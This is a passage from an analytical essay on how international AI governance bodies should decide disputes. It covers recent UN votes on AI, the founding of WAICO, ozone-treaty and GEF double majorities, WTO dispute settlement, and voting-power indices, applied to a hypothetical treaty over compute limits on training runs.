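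The choice of initiatives explains part of the gap. Two of the seven came from the G7 and the G20, which most states cannot join, and the count left out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted. Most of the seven also produced only voluntary commitments. So the 118 states mainly missed the chance to help write the early texts, but these often become the starting point for later rules.

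In Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres told an AI conference that the technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that every nation needed a seat at the table, but he did not propose that a majority should settle disputes. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks together with China, has made a similar demand. When the General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, Iraq's delegate asked on the group's behalf for "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance, according to the UN summary of the meeting. The group was asking to take part in making rules, which leaves open whether a majority should be able to bind the states that vote against them.

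One of the two bodies is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report each year on AI's opportunities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for every member state. The Assembly created both by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the experts and lost 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay voted with it. The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind", as the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records, and called the two bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States was thus denying that the UN should vote on such matters by appealing to the same principle that other states use to claim an equal vote on AI.

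The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, its chairs are supposed to consult governments before then and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything of substance. Majority voting would be one way to reach decisions without everyone's agreement.

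Demand for a say is growing. The General Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

### Equal votes in Shanghai

China has gone further than the UN by founding an AI organisation that can decide by vote. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed by the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer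 to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

According to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026), WAICO's council can meet only if two thirds of its members attend, and it must first try for consensus. If that fails "after every effort", two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With the original 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 could make a decision if all 20 voted. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which would be enough if one of the 20 abstained. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Two members could then hold a valid meeting, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

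So in a full WAICO, China could lose a vote to a coalition of much smaller states. China is the only state able to enforce AI rules that has founded an AI body on those terms. It has not risked much so far. According to the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source software. None of these would require China to punish anyone or stop a training run. The 37 signatories also make up less than a fifth of the UN's membership and do not include the United States, so WAICO's votes cannot be taken as the opinion of most states.

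### The vote of November 2026

The closest thing to a test of majority decision on AI came in late November 2026, in the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua (Kommersant, *Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026), and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) calls this the deepest institutional split over AI the UN has recorded.

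The text was mild. It endorsed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue after their first year and affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. It also called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, and it left out military uses. During the talks, some states complained that Russia was opening a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the Dialogue's summary and focusing too much on open-source technology. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that Russia had removed the most contentious passages. He said the remaining opponents objected to putting developing countries first and to criticism of a few companies and states for holding most of the technology.

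The opponents gave other reasons. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN review before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Several of these governments had welcomed the scientific panel in February, so their opposition does not show that they reject a UN role in AI. Not every developing country supported Russia, either. Zambia abstained because poorer countries still had no secure funding to attend the next Dialogue.

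EconoTimes names Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway as "also" voting against, which implies that the United States voted no. No news report of the vote states how China voted, despite the headline on the article by Mills. The two Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, and two other votes at the same meeting had 183 and 184.

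Whether a majority of states supported the draft depends on how one counts. The 79 states in favor were 58% of those voting yes or no, which is how the General Assembly measures a majority, but only 41% of the UN's members. A majority of all members would have required 97 votes. Under WAICO's two-thirds rule, the draft would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast, so it would have failed by that measure too. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, and a different result is unlikely because the same states sit in both bodies.

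Russia's support for majority decisions has limits when a resolution touches its own weapons. In late 2025 another committee of the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution about the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the UN summary lists Russia, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. The United States, whose own weapons the resolution also touched, voted no as well. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that a separate text on military AI might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

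None of these votes bound the losing states. Losing states would have to accept much more under a binding majority vote on AI, and powerful states have ignored majorities before.

### A majority of states and a majority of people

The main objection to one vote per state, which Romulo raised in 1945, is that it gives people in small countries far more weight than people in large ones. The 97 least populous UN members would form a majority, but by the UN's 2024 estimates they have about 280 million people between them, roughly as many as Indonesia and 3.4% of the world's population. Even a two-thirds majority, which takes 129 states, could represent less than 9% of the world's people.

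Defenders can answer that this coalition of smaller states is only theoretical, since it would unite Israel with Lebanon and Switzerland with Eritrea against every large country. Real majorities usually include some very populous states. The Group of 77 and China together have about four fifths of the world's people, so when that bloc votes together, a majority of states also represents most of humanity. This is a good reply to the extreme case, but a few very small states could still settle a close vote.

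If votes were weighted by population instead, the governments of seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could outvote the other 186 on everything, because those seven have just over half of the world's people. Smaller countries would then have good reason to stay out of the body. Many federations give their smaller members extra weight for this reason. In the United States Senate, for example, Wyoming and California have two seats each.

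Defenders can also reply that rival proposals represent people badly. The United States and China, which would run the council that Scher and colleagues propose, have about 22% of the world's population. The nine founding states of Forethought's project have about 9%, and the United States, with 4%, would hold 52% of the project's votes. Anyone who rejects equal votes for states because they represent people badly should reject these proposals too, unless another advantage, such as the power to enforce the rules, makes up for the poor representation.

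The reply does not show that a majority of states measures what people want. The case for equal votes then depends on the claims of states and peoples to govern themselves, which are a stronger reason to protect small countries than to let them overrule large ones. Some defenders therefore accept a double majority, which adds a second count by population.

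## The case for joint decisions and independent judges

A double majority would require support from most of the strongest states and from most states overall, so neither group could decide a dispute alone. Another option is to give the dispute to judges who answer to neither group. People who favour these arrangements usually start from the moral claims that the power to enforce a ruling gives nobody the right to make it, and that nobody should judge their own case.

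### Power, knowledge and the right to decide

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), argued against a right of the strongest, saying that calling force a right adds nothing to it. A robber with a pistol can make a traveller hand over a purse, and it is prudent to comply, but the traveller has no duty to do so and would do nothing wrong by hiding the purse. If force did create rights, the right would pass to anyone who became stronger, and people could rightly disobey as soon as they could do it safely.

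If control of chips were all that entitled the three chip makers to rule on Belmark's training runs, Belmark could rightly ignore their rulings once it had built its own chip factories. Every other member would also have a reason to build factories, which would work against the treaty's aim of limiting computing power.

Few defenders of the enforcing states rely on force alone, though. Rousseau's argument rules out only the inference that these states should decide disputes because they alone can enforce the rules. It doesn't refute the arguments from burden and participation, or Finnis's argument about the need for a settlement, because each appeals to something besides power, such as a burden the state must bear or a benefit to everyone else.

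Enforcing states might also claim to know more. Their engineers build large AI systems and can probably tell whether one training run continued another. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's skill, for example, does not entitle her to operate without the patient's consent. Where people have not consented, Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if every reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. He discounts some objections, such as those of people who just want to dominate others, so Belmark could not defeat a ruling merely by disliking it. But a neutral state could reasonably doubt engineers whose employers compete with the company in Belmark.

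The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of an exchange on the website Cato Unbound, that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point against majority rule, and Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority gives orders just as a panel of experts would. Estlund thinks a procedure must be both acceptable to reasonable people and better than chance at finding the right answer. Fairness alone is not enough, because a coin toss is fair but does no better than chance.

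Estlund's model is the jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make juries fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent. A jailer acts wrongly by freeing a prisoner after privately deciding that the jury made a mistake. In this analogy, the chip makers are the jailers. The analogy is loose, since Estlund was writing about citizens and their own state. The analogy also counts against a vote of 40 governments, since few of them would have studied the evidence on how many operations a company used. It is less useful for deciding where to set the limit, which depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept.

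### Judging one's own case

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that people living without a government lack settled law, an impartial judge, and often a power strong enough to carry out a just sentence. Everyone may judge and punish wrongs, which Locke thought made people too harsh in their own cases and too careless in other people's.

Members of an AI treaty could judge disputes out of self-interest or without enough care. A chip-making state would be quick to find Belmark in breach if its companies competed with Belmark's, and slow to do so if it sold to Belmark. A distant member with no stake in the dispute might vote without reading the inspectors' report.

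Under Locke's remedy, people keep their strength but give up the right to punish on their own judgment. They promise to use that strength to help carry out the law, which "indifferent and upright judges" apply. The chip-making states would likewise keep their factories and export controls, and would promise to use them as the judges ruled.

A ban on judging one's own case is simple to apply to the accuser and the accused. If Ardenia and Belmark had both abstained, the vote of 20 to 20 would presumably have become 19 to 19. If the council that Scher and colleagues propose adopted such a ban, neither China nor the United States could block a finding against itself. The ban is harder to apply to states that are not parties to the case but have an interest in the result. If every government with a stake in AI stood aside, no one would be left to vote, and a majority of states that wanted cheaper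 access to the technology would be no more impartial than the chip makers. The principle therefore supports outside judges more clearly than any way of dividing votes among governments.

### A standard for legitimate institutions

Even impartial judges need a right to rule on a state's conduct. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* when an international body has normative legitimacy. On their account, officials of a legitimate body may make rules and penalize disobedience, and people subject to a rule have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even if they think the rule is bad. Someone who has joined a club and agreed to follow its rules has such a reason.

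They consider three simpler tests and reject them. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to give an institution. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy cannot freely refuse to join a body like the WTO when staying out would harm it so much, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests. The third test, worldwide democracy, cannot be met because the world has neither a shared public debate nor the institutions to support one.

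Their own standard has several conditions. Applied to the treaty that Belmark signed, they might come out like this:

| Condition | What it might require in the Belmark case |
|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democracies that respect rights | Such members go on supporting the treaty, though a few may stay out |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Members do not persist in violating basic human rights, for example by cutting off food to punish Belmark |
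| Comparative benefit | The treaty limits dangerous training runs better than any feasible alternative |
| Institutional integrity | Members hold the chip makers' own companies to the same 10²⁸ limit |
| Reliable information for those who hold the body to account | Inspectors give all 40 governments their estimates in a form they can use |
| Openness to challenge | The body publishes its reasons, and outside researchers can dispute both the estimates and the rules |

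Buchanan and Keohane argue that a body has a stronger claim to legitimacy when it meets more of their three conditions, which are moral acceptability, benefit and integrity. A body that fails one of them may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it can correct itself.

The standard does not require a particular voting rule. Three chip makers could meet it if democracies kept consenting and the three published their evidence, while a closed vote of all 40 members might fail it. Buchanan and Keohane warn that the World Bank has long been closely accountable to its biggest donors but has given the people affected by its rules no meaningful role. A council of enforcing states would probably have the same fault. But they also think powerful states generally threaten weak ones less inside an institution than outside it, which is a reason to accept some privileges that keep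 the powerful in. The benefit condition also matters in designing a court, because a court whose rulings have no effect provides little benefit and so has a weaker claim to rule.

Someone still has to judge whether the court meets the standard, and a state that has just lost a case will be tempted to decide that it doesn't. Buchanan and Keohane rely on journalists, campaigners and researchers outside the institution to check everyone's claims. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. Outside checks may be weaker for AI than for trade or pollution, because companies and armed forces keep so much of the evidence secret.

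### Who makes the enforcers obey?

Defenders of letting the enforcing states decide disputes reply that separating judges from enforcers works only until the enforcers dislike a ruling. Police officers carry out court judgments because the government above them can dismiss those who refuse, but no higher power can do the same to a state that makes chips.

Domestic courts, too, rely on governments to obey them, since no separate force stands above a country's army and police. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Although Truman commanded the armed forces and the Court had none, he returned the mills the same day. Defying the Court would have set him against the many officials, politicians and voters who expected presidents to obey it. Such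 expectations are not always enough, and Georgia kept two missionaries in prison for ten months after the same court ruled in their favour in 1832.

The reply is right that conditions are worse between states. A president depends on the cooperation of millions of people, who can withdraw it. Each of the three chip makers has only two rivals, and customers have no other suppliers. A judge could bind the chip makers only if they valued the treaty more than winning a particular case, which is close to the condition that Maggi and Morelli set for accepting a majority vote. Existing institutions provide some evidence of how often that condition holds.

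### Two majorities for the ozone layer

Making sure that the powerful have agreed in advance reduces the need to force them later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Its original text, printed in the *Official Journal of the European Communities* (1988), used consumption of these chemicals as a second measure of support:

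- The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986.
- To tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, the parties had to try for consensus. If that failed, they needed two thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that voted against it.
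- A cut of 50% in the main chemicals would apply from July 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, with two thirds of the consumption, decided otherwise.

The last rule reversed the usual effect of deadlock. Since the cut was already in the treaty, a minority could use its blocking power only to protect the stricter limit. An AI treaty could do the same if its limit on training runs tightened on a fixed date unless both majorities voted to relax it.

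Consumption roughly indicated which countries would have to change most, so the rule followed the burden argument. It also gave the countries doing most of the damage power over the remedy. The big consumers also mattered to enforcement, because parties had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. In a 1991 law journal article on the protocol, Gallagher describes these trade restrictions as the main incentive to join.

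In June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced the consumption test. According to UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), a last-resort vote would still need two thirds of the parties present and voting, but also a majority of the voting parties that qualified for special treatment as developing countries and a majority of the other voting parties. To qualify, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year.

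Suppose that 90 qualifying developing countries and 30 industrial countries all vote. A proposal needs 80 votes, including at least 16 from industrial countries, so it fails if only 80 developing countries support it. The industrial countries cannot pass a proposal on their own either, but they can if 50 developing countries join them.

The old test had given developing countries very little say because they used so little of the chemicals. By 1990 their participation mattered much more. As Gallagher recounts, new measurements had shown that the 1987 limits were far too weak, and more than 80 governments had agreed in principle to phase out the main chemicals by 2000. The phase-out would achieve much less if India and China, which had not joined the treaty, expanded their production. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the London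 meeting's opening speaker said that providing money and technology to developing countries was a major task. The amendment that changed the voting rule also created a fund for their extra costs. The two majorities fit that bargain, since one group would pay and the other would give up cheap chemicals, and each could now stop the other from changing the terms alone.

The parties to the ozone treaty have made their adjustments by consensus and have not used the vote. The treaty therefore shows that rich and poor countries can accept this rule, but not how it works in a bitter dispute. The possibility of a vote may still influence the bargaining. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how a chair threatened to call a vote in 2012 when governments could not agree who should lead a negotiating group. They settled on co-chairs without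 voting.

Climate negotiators never adopted a similar rule for their main decisions. In 1995 they were moving towards a double majority of donors and recipients for decisions about money, but the United States and some EU countries insisted on consensus. Oil-exporting states then proposed a three-quarters vote for everything, which donors would never accept. Almost thirty years later the climate talks still had no general voting rule. Governments that would lose a veto under a double majority usually have to agree to it first.

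Someone must also decide which states belong to which group. The ozone parties began by counting all 126 members of the Group of 77 as developing countries, along with China and three others. Gallagher notes that by 1991 they had moved Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates out of the special category for developing countries because those four consumed too much. The grouping would matter even more in the AI treaty, because if the three chip makers formed one of its two groups, any two of them could block a decision that the other 38 members supported.

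### Members and money at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, counts financial contributions directly in its voting. It began as a pilot in 1991, with the World Bank in a leading role. Donors preferred the Bank's system, which tied votes to contributions, while developing countries wanted equal votes, as in the UN. In Geneva in March 1994, representatives of 73 countries agreed on a permanent structure, according to IISD (2021), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

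GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* lets any UN member join, whether or not it contributes. A council of 32 runs the facility, with 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed ones and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union (GEF, 2024). Most council members represent a group of countries. If the council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of all participating countries and of countries that together have provided 60% of all contributions. Both percentages are based on the full total, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

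The chip ban on Belmark would just pass the first test, and whether it passed the second would depend on who paid for the treaty. One contributor could block it alone only by providing more than 40% of the money, whereas the United States can block the IMF's biggest decisions with a much smaller share of the votes. The GEF's thresholds therefore protect donors as a group much more than they protect any single donor.

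The GEF almost never holds formal votes. It amends even its founding document by consensus, as in its *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a draft decision for that year's assembly. But the GEF gives out grants, and members who disagree about a grant can change its size or conditions until enough of them are satisfied. Bargaining in the same way over whether Belmark's two runs exceeded 10²⁸ operations would make the finding meaningless.

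Extra groups make agreement harder still. Forethought notes, for example, that decisions by the International Seabed Authority's council need separate approval from four groups of states. When the required majorities disagree, the proposal normally fails. That may be acceptable for a new rule or a chip ban, which can wait for a better proposal. But in a dispute over a breach, an accused state with enough allies in either group avoids a ruling against it.

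### How the WTO's judges ruled

A court has to give an answer, and for 25 years the WTO had something close to one. A case went through these steps:

1. A government that believed another member had broken the trade rules asked for talks. If they failed after 60 days, it could demand a panel.
2. Three panellists, normally from countries outside the dispute, heard both sides and wrote a report. If the two governments could not agree on the panellists, the head of the WTO could choose them.
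3. Either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. It had seven members with four-year terms, and three of them heard each case.
4. The whole membership adopted the final report unless every member objected.
5. The loser had a reasonable time to change its policy, with 15 months as a guideline.
6. If it did not comply or offer acceptable compensation, the winner could ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members had to allow this unless all of them objected. Arbitrators could limit the retaliation to the value of the trade that the violation was costing the winner.

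Before the WTO opened in 1995, members could adopt a dispute panel's report only by consensus, so the losing side could block it. Reversing that rule took the veto away from even the largest economies. The United States was among the governments that asked for the change.

Judges decided whether a member had broken the rules. The winning government then chose whether to punish that member, and arbitrators limited how severe the punishment could be. No state had to impose a punishment it opposed. This addresses the burden argument without giving any enforcing state control over the verdict.

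### Why retaliation favours large economies

Because winners had to punish losers themselves, a ruling was worth more to some winners than to others. Retaliation hurts the loser only if the loser sells a lot to the winner, and it makes imports more expensive for the winner's own people. A large market can usually bear this. After the EU won a case against an American tax break for exporters, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate against about $4 billion of trade a year. The EU began raising tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break in October.

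In 2005 the Appellate Body also ruled against the United States in a dispute with Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, over American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead. WTO members gave formal permission in 2013, but Antigua has not used it, and the United States has not brought its law into line with the ruling.

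Mexico proposed in 2002 that a WTO member that won a dispute should be able to transfer its right to retaliate to another member, which would have let small countries retaliate through larger markets. The members did not adopt the idea. It would suit AI, because a small state that proved its case could ask a chip-making state to impose the penalty. If the guilty state itself made chips, the other two chip-making states would have to act together, and even then a chip ban would have little effect.

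Two features of the WTO system would cause trouble even among equally powerful states. Its cases often took years, and its penalties applied only to violations that continued after the deadline for compliance, not to earlier harm. A government can remove an illegal tariff, but a company that finishes an illegal training run still has the model. An AI tribunal would need the power to order a pause while it heard the evidence, which WTO panels never had.

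### How one member stopped the appeals

The WTO Appellate Body's rulings took effect unless every member objected, but appointing its judges required consensus, so any member could leave it short of judges. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, because it objected to rulings he had joined. From 2017 it blocked every appointment, under presidents of both parties.

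American officials complained that the Appellate Body invented obligations governments had never accepted, treated its earlier rulings as binding precedents and missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. They were especially angry about rulings against how the United States calculated tariffs on goods sold below their normal price. Some other governments shared some of these complaints.

The complaint about invented obligations has some merit because governments had no practical way to overrule the judges. A ruling took effect almost automatically, but in practice the members sought consensus before issuing an official interpretation to correct one. Judges could therefore develop the law case by case. The same could happen with the AI treaty. If judges decided that "a run" covered linked runs, they would change what the limit meant for every company, and 40 divided governments might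 be unable to change it back.

In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three Appellate Body members ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. The last one left in November 2020. A losing government could now, in effect, veto a ruling again by appealing to a body with no judges. While the appeal was pending, WTO members could not adopt the panel's report or authorise retaliation. The United States appealed in this way in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

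At the start of 2026, all seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body were still empty. By then, 130 of the WTO's 166 members supported a proposal to begin filling them, and the United States had blocked it more than 80 times. Panels can still hear cases, but either side can prevent a binding result by appealing, unless the two have agreed on another way to handle appeals.

In 2020 the EU, China and other World Trade Organization (WTO) members set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten take each case, and their decision binds both sides without a vote. More than 50 WTO members now belong, counting the EU's states separately. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States and India have not joined.

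The arrangement has produced few decisions, but one is relevant to technology disputes. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. China had agreed in advance to a procedure in which it could not veto the result. This is some evidence that a great power will submit to independent judges on commercial technology, though the stakes are much lower than in a ruling that would halt a leading AI project. The arrangement cannot settle a dispute between China and the United States, because the United States has not joined.

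The EU prepared for opponents who refuse arbitration. In 2021 it changed its law so that it could retaliate against a government that lost to it before a panel and then blocked the result by appealing. Antigua could pass a similar law but would gain little from it.

The founders of an AI tribunal could make it harder to shut down than the Appellate Body. They could let judges stay in office until replacements arrive, or have the members elect judges by a double majority like the one the ozone parties adopted. Either rule would have kept appeals going in December 2019. The United States could still have refused to comply with the rulings, as it had with those Antigua won.

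## How much power a tie-breaking vote gives

The states that enforce a treaty would vote like everyone else, and their right to break ties would matter only when the others had failed to settle a question. That makes the right seem small, but governments tend to fight over close questions, so opponents can say that whoever breaks ties has control.

Some of this disagreement is arithmetic. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's power as the probability that changing that one vote would change the result. A voter whose vote would change the result is called pivotal.

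### Ties among 192 states

Suppose that one UN member chairs a meeting of the other 192 and votes only if they tie. Suppose also that every state votes yes or no, that each is equally likely to do either, and that no state's vote depends on another's, as if each government tossed a coin. The votes can then fall in 2¹⁹² equally likely ways. The number of ways with exactly 96 on each side is C(192, 96), the number of ways to choose 96 states out of 192. So the chance of a tie is:

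C(192, 96) / 2¹⁹² ≈ √(2 / (π × 192)) ≈ 0.058

A chair who votes only in ties would decide about 5.8% of votes, or one in 17. An ordinary member of a body of 193 has the same power, because its vote also changes the result only when the other 192 split evenly.

A chair who votes as a member and then votes again to break a tie has more power. In a body of 192, such a chair is pivotal whenever the other 191 states split 96 to 95. If the 96 favour the motion, the chair can join them and pass it, or side with the 95 to create a tie and then break it against the motion. If the 96 are opposed, the chair can join them and defeat the motion, or create a tie and pass it. The chair is pivotal 11.5% of the time and an ordinary member 5.7%, so the casting vote adds about as much power as a second ordinary vote would.

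Ties are more common in smaller groups. The 40 members of the treaty that Belmark signed would tie in 12.5% of votes if each member decided its vote by tossing a coin.

Neither of the UN's main AI votes in 2026 was a tie. The closer one, November's committee vote, would have been a tie only if 11 states had changed sides.

### Breaking deadlocks

The power to break deadlocks is worth far more than the power to break ties, again assuming that members vote by coin toss. The treaty requires 27 of 40 votes for a chip ban, and neither side would reach 27 on about 96% of proposals. An outside chair who could break deadlocks would decide all of these, while one who could only break ties would decide 12.5% of proposals. In a body of 192 members, either side would reach two thirds less than once in 100,000 votes, so the chair would decide almost every proposal.

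A high voting threshold normally protects the minority, because a proposal without broad support fails. But if one state can decide whenever no side reaches the threshold, raising the threshold gives that state more power and the minority less protection.

Even an ordinary casting vote can give control to a member that already has many votes. Lecture notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, give the example of three members with two, one and one votes, where a decision needs three. The largest member can block anything but needs a partner to pass anything. The only possible tie is the largest member against the other two, so if it also breaks ties, it wins every vote. If one of the smaller members breaks ties instead, the largest loses its veto, any two members can win, and all three have equal power.

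### Vetoes and the Shapley-Shubik index

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index for comparing the power of members with different rights in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The index assumes that members declare their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support first satisfies the rules for passing the proposal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal, so members' indices add up to 100%.

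The UN Security Council now has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes, and each of the five permanent members can veto it. (In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, but the calculation ignores abstentions.) An elected member is pivotal only if it is the ninth to declare support and all five permanent members are among the first eight:

1. The chance of being ninth is 1/15.
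2. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 groups drawn from the other 14 members. All five permanent members are in 84 of those groups.
3. The elected member's index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.19%.

The ten elected members together have 1.9% of the voting power. The permanent members have the other 98.1%, or 19.6% each, which is 105 times as much as each elected member has.

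Adding elected seats barely changes the permanent members' share of power. They had 98.7% before the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. The enlargement slightly cut each elected member's power index, from 0.22% to 0.19%. The Council's rules are equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with 39 needed to pass, according to Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council*. On that count, the elected members have 22% of the votes but less than 2% of the power.

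It is easy to read too much into the 98% figure, though, because it depends on how power is measured. Another common measure, the Banzhaf index, gives equal weight to every possible group of supporters instead of every possible order. There are 848 groups that can pass a resolution. Each permanent member is essential to all of them, while each elected member is essential to 84. By this measure, the permanent members hold 83.5% of the power, and each is about ten times as powerful as an elected member. Their privilege is large by either measure, but about ten times larger by the first.

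There is no special reason to treat either as the true probability. Kurz and Napel (2018) show in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* that the Shapley-Shubik index equals the chance of being pivotal only if votes are "exchangeable", meaning that the probability of a voting pattern depends on how many members vote yes and not on which ones. The voting records of the United States and Russia make that assumption implausible.

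The permanent members' 98% share of power in the index mostly reflects their ability to block resolutions, not pass them. The five still need four elected members' votes to pass one, so seven elected members voting together can stop them.

### The 85% rule at the IMF

The United States held 16.49% of the votes at the IMF in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). That is enough to veto the IMF's biggest decisions, which need 85% of the votes, but not ordinary decisions, such as approving a loan, which need only 50%.

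Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates Banzhaf indices for the IMF's highest body at different thresholds. For the four largest members:

| Member | Share of votes | Index at 50% | Index at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

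With a 50% threshold, the United States has more power than its share of the votes suggests. With an 85% threshold, it appears to have no more power than Germany, although it is the only one of the four that can block a decision alone. This is because most groups that reach 85% only just reach it, so they would fall short without Germany, just as they would without the United States. The index measures each member's share of the influence over whether a proposal passes. It does not measure how few proposals would get 85% if members voted at random.

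States can block a decision if together they hold more than 15% of the votes. Japan, China and Germany could do this with their combined 17.5%, but Brazil, Russia, India and China have only 13.5%. European countries could also block a change to the quota formula if they voted together, according to researchers at Boston University (2025).

A state with a veto of this kind can use it to keep the veto. Boston University calculates that if the IMF redistributed all its quotas by its own formula, the American share of the votes would fall to 13.99%, too little for a veto, while China's share would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. But changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can prevent it. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) observes that the United States has let its voting share fall over time to make room for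 new members, while keeping enough votes to block major decisions.

The United States can also block an IMF decision without voting against it. In 2023 the members approved a quota increase that could not take effect without American participation. By December 2025 Congress had still not authorised the increase, though both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked it to.

### What 52% of the votes would buy

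In the AGI project that Forethought proposes, the United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide every simple-majority vote alone and the other members could never change the outcome.

A major decision takes two thirds of the votes, so the United States would need another 14⅔ percentage points to pass one. The eight other founding members have 15 points between them, which brings all nine founders to 67%, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight have equal shares and one dissents, the remaining founders have 65.1% and need votes from other members.

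Countries that are not founders could supply the extra votes the United States needs, since they can hold up to 33% of the shares, more than twice what it needs. Under the draft treaty, the United States could pass a major decision by adding only their votes to its own, even if every other founder objected. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four of the other eight could together block a decision.

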